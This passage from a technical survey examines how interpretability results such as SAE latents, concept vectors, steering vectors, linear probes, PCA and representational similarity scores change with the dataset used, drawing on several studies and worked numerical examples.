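Ramaswamy and colleagues ruled out polysemanticity as the explanation for 62 of these 69 neurons. Each dataset might bring out a different meaning of a polysemantic neuron, so they measured the overlap of both labels on both datasets. Only 7 neurons responded strongly to both concepts. One of them is neuron 383, which curtains fit almost as well as beds on ADE20k.

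That conclusion is doubtful because the two datasets use different names for the same things. ADE20k has "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal has "bus" and "airplane". Of the 69 neurons, 13 have the Pascal label "bus" or "airplane", and all 13 have an overlap of exactly zero with that label on ADE20k. The overlap is probably zero because ADE20k has no label with that name. If so, a neuron that responds to both tents and buses would look as if it responded only to tents.

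The count of 69 also includes some neurons whose labels are similar, such as the two that changed from "car" to "bus". But differences in naming can't explain neuron 239, because ADE20k has an annotation for horses and the neuron barely overlaps with it. The overlaps are also generally low. When a neuron's best label scores 0.07, many others may score nearly as well, and a new set of images can easily change which one comes first.

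The study has no control that compares labels from two random halves of ADE20k, so it is unclear how many of the changes come from the difference between the datasets. Still, it extends the BERT result to a different type of network. A formula chose the labels here, so the changes can't come from annotators describing the same list in different words.

### Fitting a concept vector twice

Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors. This method computes a new direction for each concept. A researcher collects activations from images that contain the concept and images that don't, then fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. With logistic regression, the classifier estimates the probability that an image with activation *x* contains the concept as

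$$P(\text{concept}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot x+b)}}$$

and the fitted weights *v* are the concept vector. The full method then checks whether a small step along *v* raises the network's score for a class such as "bedroom".

The team fitted vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset, using the 512 values in the network's second-to-last layer. They measured how well each vector worked by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the concept above one without it (0.5 for guessing). These are some of the results:

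| Concept | AUC, ADE20k vector | AUC, Pascal vector | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Tree | 0.968 | 0.892 | 0.172 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

A cosine similarity of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, so the two vectors for a typical concept are almost perpendicular. The similarity is below 0.1 for 20 of the 32 concepts. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so these vectors are only slightly more similar than random ones. None of the 32 concepts would have a match under the 0.7 threshold that researchers use for dictionaries.

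This comparison does not establish that concept vectors depend on the data more than SAE latents do. The matched fraction for dictionaries comes from searching thousands of latents for the best counterpart, while each concept vector has only one possible counterpart. Concept vectors also have no equivalent of the seed baseline. A concept that appears in 1 per cent of ADE20k has only about 120 examples in the training split, which is few for fitting 512 weights, so two vectors from the same dataset might also differ a good deal.

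The similarities also do not show whether the vectors transfer between datasets. Each AUC measures how well a vector works on its own dataset, and the team did not report how well the ADE20k vector for "sofa" finds sofas in Pascal. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect a concept in the same images if the concept affects the activations in more than one direction.

### Why the examples change the direction

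The simplest concept vector is the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept. Suppose that each activation is a sum of concept directions, and that a concept always has the same strength when it is present. If *a* is the concept's own direction and *c* its strength, the difference is

$$d = c\,a + \sum_j \left(p_j^{+} - p_j^{-}\right)c_j\,a_j$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* and *c<sub>j</sub>* are the direction and strength of some other concept *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the shares of the two groups that contain it. The network determines the directions and strengths, and the dataset determines the shares. Anything that is more common in one group than in the other becomes part of the vector.

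Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues also noticed that Pascal's bedroom images often show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A concept vector for "bed" learned from Pascal could therefore partly encode "dog".

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that all directions are at right angles and all strengths are 1, and that each dataset has ten companion concepts that are 60 percentage points more common when the main concept is present. If the datasets have no companions in common, the cosine similarity between their vectors is

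$$\frac{1}{1 + 10\times 0.6^2} \approx 0.22$$

even though the network represents the main concept identically in both.

A fitted classifier can change for another reason. If the activations in each group form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier points along

$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}d$$

The classifier therefore gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each group. If *d* = (1, 1) in both datasets, but the variances along the two axes are 1 and 4 in one dataset and 4 and 1 in the other, the classifiers point along (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.47. So the classifier can rotate even when the difference between the averages doesn't change.

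The same problem affects explanations of whole classes. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a classifier to reproduce the network's scene predictions from the objects labelled in each image. The strongest evidence for a hockey arena was a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when they used ADE20k, but a plaything and a road when they used Pascal. An explanation based on Pascal can include ice rinks only if its annotators labelled them.

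The team recommends choosing labelling data that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched the original predictions on 75.7 per cent of ADE20k images and 63.7 per cent of Pascal images, so ADE20k seems to be the better choice for this network. Even on ADE20k, about a quarter of the predictions differed, although the new layer could use everything in the activations. A layer limited to a short list of concepts would presumably match fewer.

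### Steering vectors

Researchers also use concept vectors to change what a model does. They choose a strength α and replace each activation *x* with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The vector *v* is then called a steering vector. It is usually the difference between two averages, so *v* = *d*. The formula for *d* shows that adding *v* to an activation adds the intended concept, but also every companion, in proportion to how unevenly that companion was distributed between the two sets of examples.

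In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. They found that the two sources also differed in formatting, including how often a prompt ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before training their probes. A steering vector computed from the original prompts would have contained a component for brackets as well as one for harmful intent.

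Researchers can reduce the problem by writing examples in pairs that differ only in the concept, which makes *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>+</sup> equal to *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup> for everything else. This works only for companions the writer has thought of. It also doesn't guarantee that the vector will have the same effect on other prompts, because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear and may respond differently to the same change.

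The choice between a classifier's weights and a difference of averages may matter more for steering than for detection. In the online discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter described experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified well but their directions were useless for steering, while the difference between class averages worked for both classification and steering. This report is informal, but the factor Σ<sup>−1</sup> could explain the result. It turns the classifier towards whatever separates the groups most cleanly in that dataset, which may not be what the concept adds.

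A direct way to test data dependence would be to compute a steering vector for the same concept from each of two datasets, then try both vectors on prompts from both datasets. If each vector worked only on prompts similar to the examples used to compute it, its effect would be specific to the dataset.

### Linear probes on new kinds of text

A linear probe's transfer is easy to measure because its accuracy on a new dataset is a single number. Answerability, or whether a model has enough information to answer a question, is a useful concept to test because it can take many forms. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes for answerability on the chat version of Gemma 2. They used the last token's activation on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages followed by questions.

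On other SQuAD questions, the probes were 85 to 90 per cent accurate. The team then tested them on four datasets in which questions are unanswerable for different reasons:

| Dataset | An unanswerable example | Result in layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage doesn't contain the answer, as in SQuAD | The probe does about as well as the best SAE latents |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question comes with a passage from another example | The SAE latents do badly |
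| Equations | A variable has no value | The probe and several SAE latents do well |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of someone who isn't famous | The probe does badly, and a few SAE latents do well |

Results were generally worse in layer 20. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could considerably reduce performance on the other datasets, although the task and the number of examples were the same. Heindrich and colleagues point out that BoolQ contains only one type of unanswerable question. A probe trained on it could learn to detect a mismatch between passage and question, which wouldn't help it detect a missing variable.

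Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, so sampling error probably isn't the main reason the SQuAD probe fails on the celebrity questions. This control, which the image study lacked, shows that a direction can be stable across samples of one dataset and still depend on the choice of dataset.

Other probes transfer much better. The DeepMind team trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting its words. The 3,850 test examples came from different sources and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the training set. The probes were nearly perfect on these examples too.

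The training examples may explain the difference. The DeepMind set included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests with alarming words, so neither the wording nor the presence of a jailbreak could reliably separate the groups. This balanced out many of the companions in the formula for *d*. The answerability probes were trained on only one style of question. But the two studies also studied different concepts, so comparing them can't show whether variety in the examples is the reason.

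A probe can also do well by relying on a pattern in the dataset that is unrelated to the concept it is named after. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained a probe to distinguish human writing from text by ChatGPT. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. The probe had picked up an accidental difference in the training data, where the AI text ended in a full stop more often and the human text more often ended in a space. The team first noticed this through an SAE latent that responded to full stops and had an AUC of 0.82 on the task.

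### The same test on SAE latents

Researchers can also train a probe on the latents of an SAE instead of the raw activations. They usually pick the *k* latents whose average coefficients differ most between the two groups of examples, and fit a classifier to those. They hope that a probe on a few meaningful latents will be less likely to fit accidental patterns than one on hundreds of raw coordinates. But the result then depends on both the dataset used to train the SAE and the one used to train the probe.

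Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two types of probe on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Even without a shift in the data, the SAE probes beat the best of five other methods on only 2.2 per cent of tasks. The team had been more positive about SAEs in an earlier post, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they call the later results "substantially more negative".

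For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on 300 examples that differed from the training data. They translated the text in three tasks, altered names or substituted cartoon characters for historical figures in another three, and used harder versions of two standard language tests. Logistic regression on raw activations generally transferred better than the SAE probes.

A single SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and completely inactive on French. Tests on an English corpus would not have revealed that a label such as "mentions of living rooms" was too broad. If the SAE's training data were mostly English, a latent for the English phrase alone would have reduced reconstruction error almost as much as one for all languages.

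The team also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the loss in performance on shifted data. For three of the tasks, they asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were, and removed the least relevant ones. On two tasks, using only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the third needed all eight. The two gains are small compared with the loss caused by the shift, so most of that loss comes from the relevant latents.

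Smith and colleagues found a similar gap for harmful intent. No single latent could fit the training examples, so they used about 20 together. These latents also worked on new examples of the same kind, but on the shifted test set they did distinctly worse than a probe on the original activations. The team then trained the same kind of probe on the SAE's full reconstructions instead of a few latents. It also transferred significantly worse than the probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

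Part of the loss came from the data used to train the SAEs. The original SAEs were trained on general text in a chat format, without real conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap to the raw probe. This fits the earlier experiment in which an SAE trained on web text poorly reconstructed the refusal direction. The remaining half must have another cause, because training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better.

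The answerability results are more favourable to SAEs. The best single latent reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, below the raw probe's 0.9, but a few latents did well on the celebrity questions, where the raw probe failed. In layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues also found good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but these weren't the latents that did best on SQuAD, so selecting latents by their SQuAD accuracy would miss them. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single latent on the other datasets.

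In one case, a latent seems to have depended less on the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with the dataset on 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the models more often than the raw probe did. This makes sense because the latent's direction was fixed before anyone used the labels, so wrong labels couldn't alter it. But both had about the same overall accuracy against the models' judgements, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences where the models agreed with the dataset.

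On balance, current SAEs seem to make a probe more dependent on data. The probe still depends on the labelled examples, which researchers use to choose and weight the latents, and it can also fail because of the data used to train the dictionary. However, all three studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a weakness in those dictionaries could explain much of what their results have in common.

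### What a failed SAE probe means

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might therefore not give probes that transfer better. He thinks a fairer test would let people accept or reject latents based on their meaning. The pruning experiment on the three shifted tasks comes close to that, with a language model as the judge, and pruning helped only slightly.

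One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about the concept of harmful intent, and that he would have accepted a slightly worse result from SAEs. He thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAEs are poor.

Another commenter raised a third possibility, that the SAE might have correctly learned the model's own concept, which might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent for that concept could match the benchmark's labels on nearly all of the training data but diverge from them on jailbreaks. The latent would then fail the benchmark, but someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour would prefer the model's concept. The commenter suggested testing latents against what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, instead of against human-written labels.

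### New combinations of familiar concepts

The studies above changed the topic, language or style of the text. A dataset can also shift by combining familiar concepts in new ways, and there is a theoretical reason to expect sparse coding to help with this kind of shift.

An invented example shows the problem for linear probes. Three concepts have directions *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub> that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. The probe is trained to detect concept 1 on data that contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and its boundary is halfway between their average scores.

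| Concepts present | Should detect concept 1? | Score, probe trained without the pair 1 and 3 | Score, probe trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | No | −1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Boundary | | 0 | −0.25 |

When a probe for concept 1 is trained without examples that contain both concepts 1 and 3, the presence of concept 3 lowers its score. If both concepts appear, their effects cancel and the score is exactly on the decision boundary. Adding the missing pair to the training data rotates the probe by 30 degrees and fixes the problem, although the network hasn't changed.

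Sparse coding with the right dictionary can identify the missing pair of concepts without examples of it. If coefficients can't be negative, the representation of the pair's activation with the lowest sparsity penalty is *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>, which correctly indicates that concepts 1 and 3 are present.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why this matters more as superposition increases. Suppose that a network has *n* concepts and at most *k* are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a nonlinear method such as sparse coding can recover them from about *k* ln(*n*/*k*) dimensions, while a linear method needs about

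$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

With a million concepts and 100 active at once, sparse coding would need roughly 920 dimensions and linear probes roughly 20,000. A language model with 4,096-dimensional activations falls between the two, so linear probes might be unable to read concepts that sparse coding could recover.

They tested this on artificial activations with a known dictionary, leaving certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. When the sparse-coding method was given the true dictionary, its accuracy on the new combinations was about 97 per cent, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned the dictionary badly and was less accurate than the probe.

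SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size, and more training data didn't help them. Keeping the SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation made little difference, so the main problem was that the dictionary's vectors pointed in the wrong directions. In these tests, the extra dependence on data came from how SAEs learn a dictionary, and classical sparse coding avoided it as long as the dictionary was small enough to learn.

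The advantage is much smaller on real language models. Across eight text-classification datasets, classical sparse coding on Gemma 2 2B averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.6 for raw activations and 94.6 for a TopK SAE. Those tests used new text from the same datasets, because no public benchmark tests probes on combinations of concepts held out of training in natural text. Such a benchmark could involve training a probe for legal writing on English court rulings and French recipes, then testing it on French court rulings.

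## Principal components and similarity scores under a change of data

A probe or a concept vector describes one concept, whereas principal components and similarity scores summarise a whole layer. Principal components give the main directions of a layer's activations, and similarity scores measure how closely the layer resembles one in another network. Neither method needs labels, named concepts or a sparsity penalty, so both help to show whether data dependence requires any of these.

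### The directions of largest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance. For activations *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* with average *x̄*, the first component is the unit vector

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v\cdot(x_i-\bar x)\big)^2$$

The second component has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Both the average and the sum run over whichever inputs the researcher chose.

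The example with song titles and dates shows what this choice can do. Suppose that a title always adds 4 to the first coordinate of the activation and a date always adds 3 to the second. If a share *p* of the inputs contains a title, the variance along the title axis is 16*p*(1 − *p*), and for dates it is 9*p*(1 − *p*). In the first two of these invented corpora, titles and dates occur independently:

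| Corpus | Inputs with a title | Inputs with a date | Variance, title axis | Variance, date axis | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music forum | 50% | 10% | 4.00 | 0.81 | (1, 0) |
| History articles | 5% | 50% | 0.76 | 2.25 | (0, 1) |
| Concert listings, always both or neither | 50% | 50% | 4.00 | 2.25 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The network stays the same, but the first principal component turns by 90 degrees between the forum and the history articles, and it combines the two features in the listings.

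For rare features, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to *p*, so the variance is roughly the feature's frequency times its squared strength. This is nearly the same as the value of an SAE latent in the frequency argument, so PCA favours common concepts for much the same reason as sparse coding does. The two methods differ for features that are present in nearly every input. If every input in a corpus uses a chat format, the format has no variance and PCA cannot find it.

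PCA doesn't depend on a random seed. Two runs on the same activations give the same components, apart from their signs, unless two variances are exactly equal. But when two variances are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the components a lot. If the variances along two axes are 2.0 and 1.9, and the covariance between them changes from 0.1 to −0.1, the first component rotates by 63 degrees. The similarity between the old and new components would fall below the 0.7 threshold that researchers use to match dictionaries, although the plane containing the top two components has stayed the same.

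### Features that take up little variance

People often treat the top principal components as the most important things a layer represents. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks on a task they had designed. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had to output the value of one entry, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is hard. The networks learned to do both perfectly on new inputs, and both outputs were linear functions of the same layer.

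The follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one around 5 per cent. A plot of the top two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and did not visibly show the hard one. Someone who had only the plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

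The hard feature's direction still affected the output. When the researchers used it as a steering vector, the network changed its answer to the hard question but not to the easy one. The vector could be smaller than the one for the easy feature because the hard feature's two values were closer together.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes: the network learns the easy feature first, and it can compute the hard one in several ways, which spreads the hard feature's variance over more directions. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The gap closed when they also counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant entries.

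They also varied how common a feature was. A feature present in 10 per cent of the training data explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50 per cent, although the network computed both perfectly. They attribute the difference to common features getting more updates during training. But their test data had the same proportions as their training data, and the variance due to a feature present in a fraction *p* of the test data is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 10 per cent. The rarer feature would therefore explain about a third as much variance even if the network encoded both equally strongly. Measuring both features on balanced test data would separate the effect of learning from the effect of frequency in the test data.

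The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In one experiment, ResNets (image networks with skip connections between layers) represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore have no standard correction to apply to the variances.

Changing the inputs can help, however. If a researcher examined only inputs on which the easy feature had the same value, that feature would contribute no variance. In the example above, the hard feature's share would then rise from about 5 per cent to about 10, assuming the contributions are additive. But the researcher would have to know about the easy feature and suspect that it was obscuring another feature.

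### Scoring how alike two networks are

Two networks can have layers of different sizes, and even layers of the same size have unrelated coordinates, so researchers can't compare their directions one by one. Instead, they usually run the same *n* inputs through both networks, make an *n* × *n* table for each network that records how similarly it represents every pair of inputs, and compare the two tables.

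Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, fills the tables with distances between activations and computes the correlation between them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) usually fills them with dot products. If the rows of *X* are the first network's activations and the rows of *Y* are the second's, the tables are *K* = *XX*<sup>T</sup> and *L* = *YY*<sup>T</sup>, and

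$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\ \mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$$

The matrix *H* subtracts the average activation over the inputs, and tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score is 1 if the centred tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Every entry of *K* and *L* belongs to a pair of inputs, so no term in the formula describes the networks independently of the inputs.

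An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two image networks both encode whether a picture shows an animal. The first also encodes whether the scene is outdoors, and the second whether the picture contains writing. Each feature has its own axis and the same strength, and the features occur independently. If the animal feature has variance *u* and the other two each have variance *w*, then with many pictures the score is

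$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{u^2}{u^2+w^2}$$

If animals appear in half of the pictures, and outdoor scenes and writing each appear in a tenth, the score is 0.89. If animals appear in a tenth, and outdoor scenes and writing each appear in half, it is 0.11. A researcher using the first set of pictures would report that the networks are nearly identical, while one using the second would report that they have little in common.

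The gap between 0.89 and 0.11 would remain with a billion pictures, because the two researchers are sampling from different populations. Sampling error, by contrast, affects every statistic computed on a sample and usually shrinks as the sample grows. For two layers of *d* independent random numbers, for example, the expected CKA score on *n* inputs is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), because with few inputs even unrelated tables look alike. With 1,000 dimensions, the score is about 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.01 for 100,000. Whether differences between populations change CKA scores enough in practice to alter a scientific conclusion is an empirical question.

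### Random networks that look alike

Similar pictures tend to stay similar after a layer or two of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed that this alone can produce a high CKA score. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to all the weights of a trained ResNet, and the first layers of these networks scored 0.99 on 20 small photographs. A trained ResNet and a version of it trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95.

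Their remedy is to remove what the inputs already have in common. They build a third table, *K*<sub>0</sub>, from the raw pixels, and subtract the multiple of it that best predicts the network's table:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0$$

After this correction the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, so the order of the two pairs reversed.

Cui and colleagues then changed the data directly. They made six copies of a trained network with increasing amounts of noise in the weights. The less noisy copies should be more similar to the original on any images. They computed the scores on 19 versions of a photo collection, each corrupted in a different way, such as by blur or altered contrast, and checked whether each copy scored clearly higher than the next noisier one. The CKA scores did so in only 18 per cent of cases, or 29 per cent after the correction. When they instead drew different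 images from a single version, the figures were 65 and 80 per cent. This control suggests that the change of domain disrupts the scores more than sampling error does.

The 18 per cent figure may overstate the problem. A comparison counted as a success only if the two copies' average scores across the 19 versions differed by more than their combined margins of error. If blur lowers the scores of all six copies equally, those margins widen even though the copies keep the same order on every version. Comparing the copies separately on each version would have shown how often their order changed.

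A test on text changed the conclusion more clearly. The team further trained copies of a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original when its language was closer to English, and they measured the closeness of two languages by how hard it was for a classifier to tell them apart. This closeness had a rank correlation of −0.36 with CKA, which would suggest the opposite, but 0.92 with the corrected score. The result comes from only four languages, and on four styles of image the correction raised the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.90.

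The correction works best in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks of a ResNet, corrected CKA separated all the trained pairs from random ones, while ordinary CKA separated either none or 28 per cent of them, depending on how the team made the random networks. In the last two blocks, neither score separated any. Cui and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may really differ there because they learned to recognise different classes of object.

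### Whether similarities carry over to other datasets

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested ordinary CKA on a much larger scale, with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They scored all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset. For each pair of datasets, they then computed the correlation between the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that the models that look most alike on one dataset also look most alike on the other, even if all the scores are higher on one of them.

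The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The paper concludes that similarities "rarely transfer" from one dataset to another, but it also describes their order as largely consistent, which fits the correlation better. At this level, the scores on one dataset account for about 57 per cent of the variance in the scores on another, so a ranking of model pairs on one dataset is a useful but far from exact guide to their ranking on another. The scores themselves changed more than their order, especially for pairs with moderate similarity.

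Some datasets, particularly medical images and photographs of aircraft, gave similarity scores that agreed with those from almost no other dataset. Scores from collections of varied everyday objects agreed best with one another. The team found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate the scores accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, so sampling error probably isn't the main reason for the disagreements on large datasets.

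The training objective clearly affected how well similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another. They carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, for example by matching two views of the same picture. They were least consistent between supervised models, which learn to sort images into given classes, and image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Architecture hardly mattered, and model size mattered less than the training objective.

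Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on class labels or captions ties a model's representation to certain categories, so it behaves less predictably on images outside them. They also note that they took the self-supervised activations from a different kind of layer, which may be further from the model's task. The training objective is also confounded with the training data, since only image-text models had learned from the largest datasets. Training models with different objectives on the same images would be a firmer test.

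### The dispute over convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models get better at their tasks, their representations become more alike, even across text and images, and approach a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence consists of similarity scores, which depend on the inputs used to compute them.

Ciernik and colleagues found that on datasets with a single kind of content, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy had similar representations, and no two accurate models had very different ones. On ImageNet this link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. A researcher could therefore find support for the hypothesis on one dataset and little on another, using the same models and the same similarity score.

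Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raise a different objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that a network's width and depth inflate some scores, and that the trend in CKA disappears after a correction for this, according to Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. The formula *d*/(*d* + *n*) shows how width can inflate a score when the number of inputs stays the same. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that a calculation for random numbers explains the scores of real networks, which are highly structured.

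Gröger and colleagues propose that models share only their local neighbourhoods. Researchers measure this with neighbour overlap, the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours (often the nearest ten) that are the same in both models. This score also depends on the inputs. If a collection has 11 pictures of each of 100 kinds of object, two models that only group pictures by kind would agree on all ten neighbours of every picture. Agreement would depend on much finer distinctions if every picture showed a spaniel.

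Bangachev and colleagues point out that the original hypothesis doesn't specify what role the inputs play, and they tested whether word frequency matters. They ordered common English words by frequency, moved a window of 500 words down the list, and measured neighbour overlap between language models and text-embedding models in each window. The overlap was highest for the most frequent words and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency. The error in an estimate from *f* examples typically scales the same way, so they conclude that models agree less about rare words because the models have learned those words less precisely. The trend persisted when they used only single-token words and when they used only one part of speech.

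If that is right, a benchmark of everyday words or pictures will show more convergence than one about rare things. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which predicts that better models will agree more, but it means that a single score for "how far two models have converged" is incomplete without a description of the inputs.

High scores can also come from a small part of what the models do. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare networks that had learned easy tasks, hard tasks or both. Networks that had learned both looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy task, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. In a second comparison, networks that had learned several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned easy tasks on the same inputs. The apparent convergence of large models might therefore mostly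 reflect the easiest features. Lampinen and colleagues also consider a more optimistic explanation, that efficient computation or the learning process pushes different systems towards the same solution.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that no method based on covariance can determine what an activation represents when several things could cause it. The earlier problem of features that always occur together is a simple case. If every boat in a dataset is on water, and water never appears without a boat, a network that encodes boats and a network that encodes water get a perfect CKA score. Adding pictures of boats in dry dock would distinguish the two networks.

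### Visual neurons and their stimuli

Neuroscientists had already encountered this problem in real neurons. They describe a neuron in the visual cortex by its receptive field, the part of the view and the kind of pattern it responds to. To estimate the receptive field, they show an animal many images and fit a model that predicts the neuron's response.

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of awake macaques while showing them two stimuli, one with the statistics of natural vision and the other a changing sequence of gratings (patterns of regular stripes). They fitted a separate nonlinear model to the responses to each stimulus, and the estimated receptive fields differed. Models of this area at the time accounted for responses to artificial stimuli such as gratings, but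 little was known about how well they applied to natural vision.

A model fitted to a neuron's responses can change with the set of images, even if the neuron doesn't. Suppose a neuron's response is the square of the contrast, and a researcher fits a straight line to it. In one set of images, the contrast is 0 or 2 equally often, and the best line has a slope of 2. In another set, the contrast is 0.5 in 80 per cent of the images and 3 in the rest, and the slope is 3.5. Both sets have a mean contrast of 1 and a variance of 1.

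*Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry* (Sharpee and Victor, 2008) compared the apparent receptive fields of real neurons under two sets of stimuli with the same averages and covariances. PCA would give identical components for two such sets, so having the same principal components doesn't guarantee that a nonlinear system will look the same on both datasets.

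The comparison with artificial networks is limited because a living neuron, unlike a unit in a trained network with fixed weights, can adapt to what the animal has recently seen. Part of a change in its receptive field may therefore be a real change in the neuron.

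## Deciding whether the data, the method or the model is responsible

When an interpretation changes with the dataset, a researcher can change one part of the analysis at a time to help identify the cause. This is possible because a trained network's weights stay fixed.

When a method finds different features on two datasets, the data are responsible if the network represents its concepts in the same way on both but the datasets contain different mixtures of them. The method is responsible if it could have found different features on the same data, or if other methods find the same features on both datasets. The model is responsible if it uses different directions for one concept in different contexts, so any accurate method should find different features on the two datasets.

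### Six controls

| What to change | What to compare it with | Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labelling data, with the direction fixed | Labels from two samples of one corpus | The labels disagree more across corpora than within one | Data: each label covers only part of what the direction responds to |
| The SAE's seed | The original SAE | The latent has no counterpart | Method: training could have produced a different direction |
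| The dictionary-training data | SAEs with new seeds on the original data | The latent reappears with new seeds but not on the new corpus | Data, through their effect on training |
| The method, such as a concept vector instead of an SAE | Concept vectors from two samples of one corpus | The concept vector also changes with the corpus | Data or model, but not sparse coding alone |
| | | The concept vector stays the same | Sparse coding |
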